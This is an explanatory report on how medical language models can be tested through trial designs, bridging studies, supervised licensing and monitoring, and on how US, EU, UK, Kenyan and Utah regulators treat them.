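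An independent board can monitor a trial for evidence that ends the uncertainty. In Kenya, the board reviewed safety after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend suspending the trial. Investigators also had to report serious events within 48 hours. The researchers did not set a rule for stopping early if the tool was clearly working, because it only advised clinicians. Such a rule would still be useful in a larger trial, since control patients would otherwise continue to miss out on a tool that works.

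Randomisation is easiest to defend when there isn't enough of something for everyone. If a health service can train staff in only 20 clinics at a time, drawing lots to decide which go first is at least as fair as starting with the clinics whose managers complain most.

### Staggered rollout

In a stepped-wedge trial, every clinic eventually gets the tool, but chance decides the order. With 60 clinics in three groups, the schedule might look like this:

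| Group of 20 clinics | January–March | April–June | July–September | October–December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Without | With | With | With |
| Second | Without | Without | With | With |
| Third | Without | Without | Without | With |

From April to September, researchers can compare clinics that have the tool with clinics that don't. They can't simply compare each clinic before and after it gets the tool, because winter illnesses, new staff or a change in record-keeping could also affect the results. The usual analysis adjusts for these changes, but it works well only if the changes affect the groups in much the same way.

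Fosset and colleagues warn that a change in the definition of a disease, such as the 2016 change for sepsis, could badly confound a trial that was already running. But in an ordinary trial with two parallel arms, the change would affect both arms on the same day, so the comparison would still be fair. A stepped-wedge trial is more vulnerable because more clinics have the tool later in the year.

A staggered rollout can show whether a tool changes common outcomes in everyday use. It is less suited to detecting harms that take a year to appear, because by then every clinic has the tool, leaving none for comparison. If the developer updates the model during the rollout, it is also hard to separate the effect of the new version from that of clinicians getting used to the tool.

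### Trials that can take in new versions

*Adaptive platform trials* (Ferreyro, Patino and Ferreira, 2026) describes a doctor in intensive care who wants to test several treatments. Separate trials would take years, duplicate work and compete for the same patients. A platform trial tests all the treatments under one master protocol, with rules for adding and dropping them as results come in.

Fosset and colleagues suggest a platform trial for predictive AI, in which each new version is added as another arm and old ones are retired. Researchers could try the same with language models. Versions tested at the same time can share one control arm. With 5,000 patients per arm, testing three versions against usual care would take 30,000 patients in separate trials but 20,000 in a platform trial. The second version can also start sooner than the first did, because the clinics, data collection and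 safety board are already in place.

A platform trial can establish whether each version does better than usual care on fairly common outcomes. It can't quickly rule out rare harms from each version, because every new one starts with no patients of its own. Researchers also have to compare each version with control patients who joined during the same period, since care may have been different a year earlier. Mahar, Webb and colleagues warn in *Platform trials* that these trials need substantially more expertise and resources than traditional ones. A national health service could probably run one, but a small clinic network would need partners.

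### Randomising all the time

A health system could also keep randomising after the tool is in general use. Suppose it has a million visits a year and withholds the language model from a random 10% of them. If serious events follow 3.5 in every 1,000 visits, the 95% confidence interval for the difference after one year would extend only about 0.4 events per 1,000 either side of the estimate, before allowing for clustering. The Kenyan trial's interval ran from about 2.6 fewer events per 1,000 to 3.4 more.

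Frequent updates would reduce this advantage. If the developer released six versions in the year, the margin for each would be about 1 event per 1,000.

Included Health (2026), an American telemedicine provider, came close to such a design. In a seven-week pilot, it gave an AI assistant to half of its patients, and clinicians read all clinical conversations every day. Needless transfers to staff fell by 65% for standard-risk questions, and the company reports a high level of safety. It has not said whether it chose these patients at random, so confounding may explain some of the difference.

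Once a tool has clearly helped patients, withholding it from 10% of them is no longer ethical. The system can then randomise patients between the old version and the new one. This compares the two versions but no longer measures R₀, so small losses could add up. If each update can cause up to 0.5 extra serious events per 1,000 patients and still pass, five updates could together cause 2.5.

### An update in the middle of a trial

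Suppose the 60-practice triage trial described earlier has 20,000 patients in each arm over a year. Half of the practices use the chatbot and half use only the phone line. In July the developer breaks its contract and replaces the frozen model. Each arm has 10,000 patients in each half of the year.

| Period | Serious harms, chatbot | Serious harms, phone line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June, old version | 44 | 52 | 8 fewer |
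| July–December, new version | 36 | 32 | 4 more |
| Whole year | 80 | 84 | 4 fewer |

After the update, harm fell from 44 to 36 in the chatbot practices, as the developer could point out, but it fell further in the phone practices, perhaps because fewer people had flu. Compared with the phone line at the same time of year, the old version of the chatbot looks better and the new one worse. The total for the whole year doesn't show this because it combines the results of both versions, and the old one is no longer in use.

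These results are not proof that the update did damage. Even without allowing for clustering, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12 fewer harms per 10,000 patients to about 20 more for the new version, and from about 27 fewer to 11 more for the old one. Detecting a difference between the two versions' effects takes about four times as many patients as detecting an average effect of the same size. The service should therefore report each period separately and, if it wants to buy the new version, continue the trial with it.

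Something similar may have happened in Kenya. Agweyu and colleagues identify the model as the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, but the first patients joined in April. Either the officers started with an earlier version or the label is imprecise.

### When does the old result still apply?

A bridging study is a small study that checks whether evidence about an old version of a tool applies to a new one. Researchers could run one for AI Consult, which reads a clinician's notes, by giving both versions the same stored notes and having doctors judge the advice without knowing which version produced it.

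Using the same notes makes this much cheaper than a new trial. Suppose that the old version makes a serious error in 5% of cases, and the researchers want to rule out a rise of one percentage point. With different patients for each version, they would need about 7,400 per version. If both versions read the same notes, and in 2% of cases only one of them makes a serious error, the number of notes needed for 80% power is about

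n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.02 / 0.01² ≈ 1,600

This method works less well for a chatbot that interviews patients. A new version may ask a question that the old one didn't, and the stored conversation won't contain an answer. Researchers would then need new conversations, preferably with patients randomly assigned to one of the two versions.

The old result is most likely to apply if the new version gives nearly the same advice, at a similar length and with a similar number of warnings, to the same kind of users. A version with better advice but three times as many red alerts could do worse, because clinicians might stop reading them. If the update lets the model order tests or talk to patients directly, the old trial provides very little evidence about the new version.

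Health authorities accept a new flu vaccine each year without another large trial showing that it prevents illness, because they know a good deal about how the vaccines work and how the body responds to them. Nobody has yet shown that better-rated advice from a language model reliably makes patients healthier, and in Kenya the notes improved but patients' health did not clearly improve. A bridging study can therefore catch an update that makes the advice worse, but it can't prove that a better-rated update is safer for patients.

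### Training and licensing a model like a doctor

Doctors qualify without a randomised trial. They pass examinations, treat patients under supervision and then get a licence to work more independently. A language model could go through similar stages. A clinician would watch every conversation at first, then read each one after it ended, and later check only a sample. Its licence could cover only certain tasks, such as repeat prescriptions for healthy adults.

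Parts of this already exist. Included Health sorts questions into standard, high-risk and emergency, and passes the riskier ones to clinicians. Google went from simulations to the supervised AMIE study, and Schaekermann and Chen describe its planned randomised trial as the next stage. Sivanathan and colleagues discuss an autonomous primary care system whose first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 96.3% of the 1,094 visits where its confidence met a threshold, and in 87.0% of the others. A licence could let such a system act alone only above that threshold. However, the evaluation left out many of the patients whose diagnosis was unclear, and false confidence may be most dangerous for them.

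Supervised stages can show how often clinicians have to correct a model, and they protect patients in the meantime. But the evidence gets weaker as supervision is reduced. If a chatbot has 5,000 conversations a week and gives dangerous advice in 1 in 1,000, clinicians who read every conversation have a 99% chance of seeing at least one case that week. If they read a random 10%, the chance falls to 39%.

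The comparison with doctors is also limited because an update can change a model's behaviour in every clinic overnight, while a doctor remains the same person after getting a licence. And a licence, like a benchmark, doesn't show whether patients do better with the model than without it. Basu's view seems reasonable that clinicians should supervise these tools for now, and that larger safety trials should come before anyone uses them autonomously on a large scale.

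### Monitoring after release

Even a good trial can't account for every later change in patients, staff or software. Nicholas Okumu, a Kenyan surgeon and AI researcher, told NPR that approved AI can still cause harm, so oversight has to continue.

Fosset and colleagues distinguish monitoring the software, including its accuracy and how many alerts it produces, from monitoring patient outcomes, such as deaths and the length of hospital stays. A service needs both, because a model can stay as accurate as before while clinicians gradually stop acting on its advice.

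In their example, a sepsis model becomes less accurate for people aged 70 or over. The hospital switches off the alerts for that group, finds that a change in routine has altered when staff enter data, and recalibrates the model. The new version then runs silently for seven days before clinicians see its alerts again. This silent testing can show whether the predictions are accurate, but not whether clinicians will respond to them well.

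Monitoring is good at catching sudden faults, such as a chatbot that stops including a crisis helpline in its replies, but poor at measuring the tool's effect on patients, because there is no control group. If deaths rise after an update, the cause could be the update or a harsh winter. If deaths stay level, they might have fallen without the tool.

Fosset and colleagues therefore propose using monitoring to decide when a new trial is necessary. A small loss of accuracy with no sign of harm would need only continued monitoring. A loss that might affect patients would lead to a new stepped-wedge trial, and after a major failure the hospital would stop using the tool until a full trial had shown that it worked. Monitoring is easier for a sepsis model, which produces a number that staff can check against what happened, than for a chatbot that gives free-text advice on hundreds of problems. To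 monitor a chatbot in the same way, clinicians would have to regularly read samples of its conversations and find out what happened to the patients.

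## Do regulators require a trial before a medical language model is used?

No regulator in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom or Kenya requires a randomised trial of every medical language model. Many never come before a regulator because the law does not count them as medical devices. Those that are reviewed can often reach the market on the basis of software tests, data from past patients, or similarity to an older product.

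### When is software a medical device?

Medical device law covers products that their makers intend for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or treating a disease. A company that sells a language model for diagnosing chest pain is probably a device maker, but selling the same model for writing, coding and conversation doesn't make it one just because some users ask about chest pain. Regulators judge intention from a product's advertising, instructions and design, so a disclaimer doesn't always exempt the product.

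This rule worked well enough when most software had one purpose. But a general chatbot can become one of a country's main sources of medical advice even if its maker never claims that it diagnoses anything. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that commercial chatbots are currently outside the remit of the US regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Even a chatbot built for health questions may be outside the FDA's remit. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, it said the service was meant to support medical care and was not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

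In the United States, software that only advises a clinician can also be exempt.

### The American exemption for decision support

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some decision support from the legal definition of a device. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, explain the FDA's reading of the law, under which software has to meet four conditions to qualify:

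1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
2. It works with medical information of the kind that clinicians discuss with each other or with patients, such as symptoms, certain test results and guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional, who makes the decision.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

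The third condition rules out software for patients. For example, an app that calculates insulin doses for someone with diabetes is a device, even if a doctor could use a similar calculation.

The FDA loosened its reading in January 2026. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that critics of the 2022 version thought the agency had added conditions that were not in the law. The FDA still considers that software giving one specific answer, instead of a list of options, fails the third condition. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules. Faruq and Deoras give these examples of software for clinicians:

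| What the software does | How the FDA treats it |
|---|---|
| Recommends an antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics | Does not intend to enforce the rules |
| Does the same, but also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection | Regulates it as a device |
| Predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Does not intend to enforce the rules |
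| Does the same for the next 24 hours | Regulates it as a device |
| Detects stroke or sepsis from a patient's information and alerts the clinician | Regulates it as a device |

Urgency is the deciding factor in the last two rows because a hurried clinician has less time to check the advice. By this standard, a language model that lists possible diagnoses for a doctor and cites its sources could well be exempt. A tool like AI Consult would be harder to classify, since some of its red alerts might concern sepsis.

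The exemption depends on clinicians catching the software's mistakes, and the evidence that they can is weak. In the Pakistani trial with planted errors, even trained doctors did worse when GPT-4o gave them wrong advice, although they had no patient waiting. The FDA recognises the problem. Faruq and Deoras write that automation bias can lead clinicians to follow incorrect advice or fail to act when the software doesn't prompt them. The agency's remedy is mainly to recommend that developers describe in plain language how they built the software, what data they used and how it performed in validation studies. This may help a clinician decide whether to trust a tool in general, but it won't show whether a particular answer is wrong. A language model can also write a convincing explanation for a bad recommendation.

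So an exempt product can reach thousands of doctors without the FDA reviewing any evidence about it, let alone a randomised trial.

### What the FDA asks of a device

The FDA sorts devices into three classes, from low risk (Class I) to high risk (Class III). Most Class III devices need full approval, which usually involves clinical studies, though the law allows studies without random assignment. Many Class II devices take an easier route called 510(k), in which a company shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market.

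UpDoc, an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin, took the easier route. FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* entry shows that the agency received the application on 29 September 2025 and cleared the app as a drug dose calculator 85 days later. The older product that UpDoc compared itself to also recommended insulin doses. With UpDoc, the clinician sets the treatment plan, and the patient reports blood sugar readings and symptoms by voice or text. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), an analysis by a consultancy that helps companies get such clearances, concludes that a language model probably handles the conversation while fixed rules calculate the dose.

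According to Innolitics, the public summary of the application lists software testing but no clinical testing. Innolitics traces UpDoc to an earlier randomised trial, run by Stanford researchers, of a voice-based system for managing insulin. That trial ended in 2022, more than a year before the company said publicly that it was using language models. The trial is useful evidence for voice-based insulin management, but it can't show how often the present model gets a spoken reading wrong or fails to pass on a symptom, which are the errors to worry about if the dose calculation is fixed.

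In its clearance letter, the FDA also approved a plan for future changes, which UpDoc can make without a new application. Innolitics reports that these changes cannot alter the dosing rules.

It is unclear whether UpDoc counts as the first authorised language-model device. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, the company describes it as the first cleared medical software with patient-facing language models. But in September 2026 a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised any device enabled by generative AI (AI that produces text or images). Perhaps the agency doesn't count a product whose medical decisions come from fixed rules. Either way, the FDA has not cleared a language model to diagnose patients or choose their treatment by itself.

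Trials are rare among authorised AI devices of all kinds. *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* (Shroff, 2026) summarises a study of 1,357 of them. Only 34 (2.5%) were linked to registered prospective trials, and researchers had evaluated only three on outcomes such as death, illness or hospital readmission. Many of these devices do narrow jobs, such as measuring a structure on a scan, for which a trial measuring deaths would be excessive. Still, the figures suggest that companies seldom run such trials unless required to.

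### What the FDA may ask in future

The FDA has taken advice on generative AI from its Digital Health Advisory Committee, whose recommendations do not bind it. The committee first discussed the subject in November 2024, and a year later it considered a hypothetical chatbot that doctors could prescribe to adults with major depression. Orrick's *FDA’s Digital Health Advisory Committee Considers Generative AI Therapy Chatbots for Depression* (2025) reports that members made recommendations on evidence before release, monitoring afterwards, labelling and how the chatbot should fit into care. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) reports that the chair said the meeting would not focus on broadly available AI tools. This left out the chatbots that people already use for support, though MedTech Dive reports that experts raised concerns about them.

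In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The agency says the paper is neither guidance nor a proposal to change policy. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes it in detail. The discussion paper grades risk by how far the software directs or takes an action and how serious the consequences would be if it were wrong. It rates suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy as low-risk and advising someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital as high-risk, even though the software only gives information. Adding "talk to your doctor" does not lower the risk.

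A developer would first test the finished product, not just the underlying model, on benchmarks. These would cover matters such as recognising emergencies, asking follow-up questions and admitting uncertainty. Sending everyone to hospital would count as a failure, as would missing emergencies. The developer would then confirm the results in one or more of five ways:

- running the software on past patients' data
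- running it silently alongside real care
- testing it with patient-actors
- having clinicians judge its output on real cases
- carrying out a prospective study, which might be a randomised trial

The paper says confirmation "might not require a prospective clinical study in every case". It also asks whether the agency could accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards.

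Innolitics strongly supports that exchange, arguing that a study before release tests one version at one moment and can bankrupt a small company, while monitoring finds failures that nobody predicted. The consultancy has an interest in cheaper clearances, but both points are fair. However, the proposed monitoring, which includes repeated benchmarks and clinicians' reviews of sampled conversations, lacks a control group.

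Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, reports that the FDA received hundreds of comments. According to Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, groups representing doctors and hospitals want developers to be responsible for safety and performance because they believe developers are best equipped to evaluate the tools. That would be a considerable change from the decision-support exemption, which relies on the clinician to do the checking. Formal policy may be a long way off. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA published its earlier discussion paper on AI in 2019 and the main guidance only years later.

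Meanwhile, MedTech Dive reports that the agency has a pilot called TEMPO, in which some companies are exempt from the usual authorisation before sale while they collect data from real use. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice.

### The European Union

European law has no equivalent of the American exemption for advice that a clinician can review. Under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment falls into at least Class IIa, the second-lowest class. The software is in Class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious decline in health, and in Class III if the decision could cause death or irreversible harm. An independent organisation called a notified body must assess products in these classes before they are sold. The regulation does not cover a general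 chatbot with no medical purpose, and neither do the American device rules.

The maker of a device has to carry out a clinical evaluation, which gathers evidence that the product is safe and performs as claimed. Under European guidance, the evaluation of software has to show that the output has a sound scientific link to the patient's condition, that the software processes its inputs correctly, and that the output is clinically useful for the intended patients. Data from past patients can be enough for some products.

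The regulation generally requires a clinical investigation for Class III devices, with exceptions for some products that closely resemble existing ones. A clinical investigation is a study in people, but it need not be randomised, so a supervised study without a control arm, like the one of AMIE in Boston, could count. No general rule requires a randomised trial, but a notified body may find the evidence for a particular product too weak without one.

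The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, adds a second set of duties. An AI medical device counts as high-risk under the Act if a notified body must assess it. Its maker then has to manage risks, check the quality of its data, keep logs, and design the system so that people can oversee it. These duties would make a trial easier to run and audit, since logs record which version gave which advice. But the Act doesn't require evidence that patients do better.

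Under the Act as passed, these duties would apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to August 2028. In either case they do not yet apply in late 2026, though the Medical Device Regulation already applies.

### The United Kingdom

In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) still applies medical device regulations from 2002, which derive from older European rules. Northern Ireland follows the EU's current device rules. The MHRA has said that a general-purpose language model is unlikely to be a medical device if its developer makes no medical claims for it, but a model that a developer adapts for medical use probably is one.

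The older rules put much medical software in Class I, where the maker itself declares that the product complies and registers it with the MHRA. Higher classes need an outside assessment. Makers need clinical evidence in every class, but the regulations do not specify a randomised trial. The MHRA has long planned to move more software into higher classes, and in September 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare.

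The National Health Service (NHS) separately requires a supplier to record how its software could harm patients and what it has done about each risk. A hospital or practice that installs the software has to do the same for its own use. A clinician with safety training signs off the work. NHS buyers also check data protection, security and how well the product works with other systems. In 2025, NHS England told its organisations that AI tools which summarise consultations would probably count as medical devices.

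These checks are good at finding foreseeable hazards. For a triage chatbot, the record might list a missed stroke as a hazard, and the supplier might add a warning and an emergency number. But the team records its own estimate of how well the warning works, and nobody has to measure it against the phone line that the chatbot replaces.

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the NHS on what to buy, publishes evidence standards for digital tools. These come closer to requiring a trial, because tools that diagnose or treat are expected to have evidence of benefit compared with current care. But the standards are voluntary and do not require random assignment.

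### Kenya

Kenya's device regulator, the Pharmacy and Poisons Board, decided that AI Consult fell outside its scope, Agweyu and colleagues report in their trial paper. So the researchers didn't apply for the Kenyan equivalent of an investigational device exemption, the permission that American researchers may need before they test an unapproved device on patients. They still needed approval from an ethics committee, the national science commission, and the counties of Nairobi and Kiambu.

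These approvals were for the research. Penda had already been using versions of the tool with patients, and the Board's decision meant it could continue without a trial. The device regulator had therefore not asked for the largest randomised test of a language model's effect on patients' health. The decision concerned one product that advises clinicians, so it does not show how Kenya would treat a chatbot that diagnoses patients directly.

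### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

In January 2026, the US state of Utah let an AI system renew prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. The company, Doctronic, signed an agreement with the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can temporarily suspend some state rules while a company tries out a product. A patient with a long-term condition answers the system's questions, and it either renews the prescription or passes the case to a doctor. The pilot covered about 190 common drugs and excluded those with a high risk of abuse, such as opioid painkillers and medicines for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

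Doctronic had given the state data from 500 urgent-care cases, in which its system's treatment plans matched those of clinicians 99.2% of the time. This is indirect evidence about prescription renewals, which require different work from diagnosing a sore throat. A patient renewing a blood pressure drug needs a check for new side effects, other medicines and overdue blood tests.

In the pilot, doctors reviewed the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system could handle that class by itself. If they found no dangerous renewals among the 250, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, by the rule of three. So the reviews could catch a system that often made serious mistakes, but could not reliably catch one that made them in 1 renewal out of 500.

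Utah and Doctronic committed to measuring how promptly patients got their medicines and whether they kept taking them, as well as access, satisfaction, safety, efficiency and cost. These are sensible measures, particularly the first two, because people who run out of a blood pressure drug may stop taking it. But the announced plan had no randomised control arm, and people who sign up for a renewal service are probably more careful with their medicines than average.

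A randomised comparison would have been fairly easy here. The state could have offered the service immediately to a random half of applicants and a few months later to the rest, who would meanwhile have renewed their prescriptions through their own doctors. Pharmacy records would have shown how often each group ran out of medicine.

Utah's agreement could waive only state rules. State law largely governs who may practise medicine and prescribe, but federal law defines what counts as a medical device.

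### Should a language model have to meet the standard for a new drug?

Since 1962, companies have had to show that a new drug works before selling it in the United States, using evidence from adequate and well-controlled studies. The rules allow several kinds of control, and occasionally a comparison with past patients is enough, so random assignment isn't always required. Most new drugs still go through randomised trials before approval, but most AI devices do not.

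A company can sell a generic drug without new trials of effectiveness if the drug contains the same active ingredient as the original and the company shows that the body absorbs both in much the same way. The 510(k) route is looser. For example, UpDoc does the same job as its predecessor but adds a conversational system that could make new kinds of mistake.

Regulators have good reasons to require less evidence for software than for drugs. A clinician can ignore bad advice, and a developer can switch off a faulty chatbot within minutes, but a drug can't be taken back once a patient has swallowed it. Medical software also varies widely in risk. Requiring a large trial of a tool that drafts referral letters would delay a small improvement and give patients very little protection. Unlike a drug, a language model may also be out of date by the time its trial ends.

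The history of drugs shows why plausible evidence isn't enough. In the 1980s, doctors gave certain drugs to heart attack survivors to suppress irregular heartbeats, which predicted death. In a large randomised trial, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, two of these drugs more than doubled the death rate even though they suppressed irregular heartbeats. A language model that improves clinicians' notes or scores well on a benchmark could likewise fail to help patients, or harm them, though nothing so far suggests harm on that scale.

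Advice can be as dangerous as a drug because it often determines which drug a patient takes. Chatbot advice to double an insulin dose can do as much harm as a badly made batch of insulin. Clinician review is not a safeguard when the software advises patients directly.

It seems reasonable, then, for the requirement to depend on what a product does. A regulator could allow low-risk tools for clinicians onto the market on the basis of tests and monitoring, and require a randomised trial before a company sells software that diagnoses or treats patients without a person reviewing each decision. Later versions could rely partly on that trial, with bridging studies, much as a generic drug relies on the original drug's trials. The FDA's discussion paper is compatible with such a rule but doesn't propose it. The rule would still not cover the general chatbots that most people use, unless lawmakers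 also changed the definition of a medical device.
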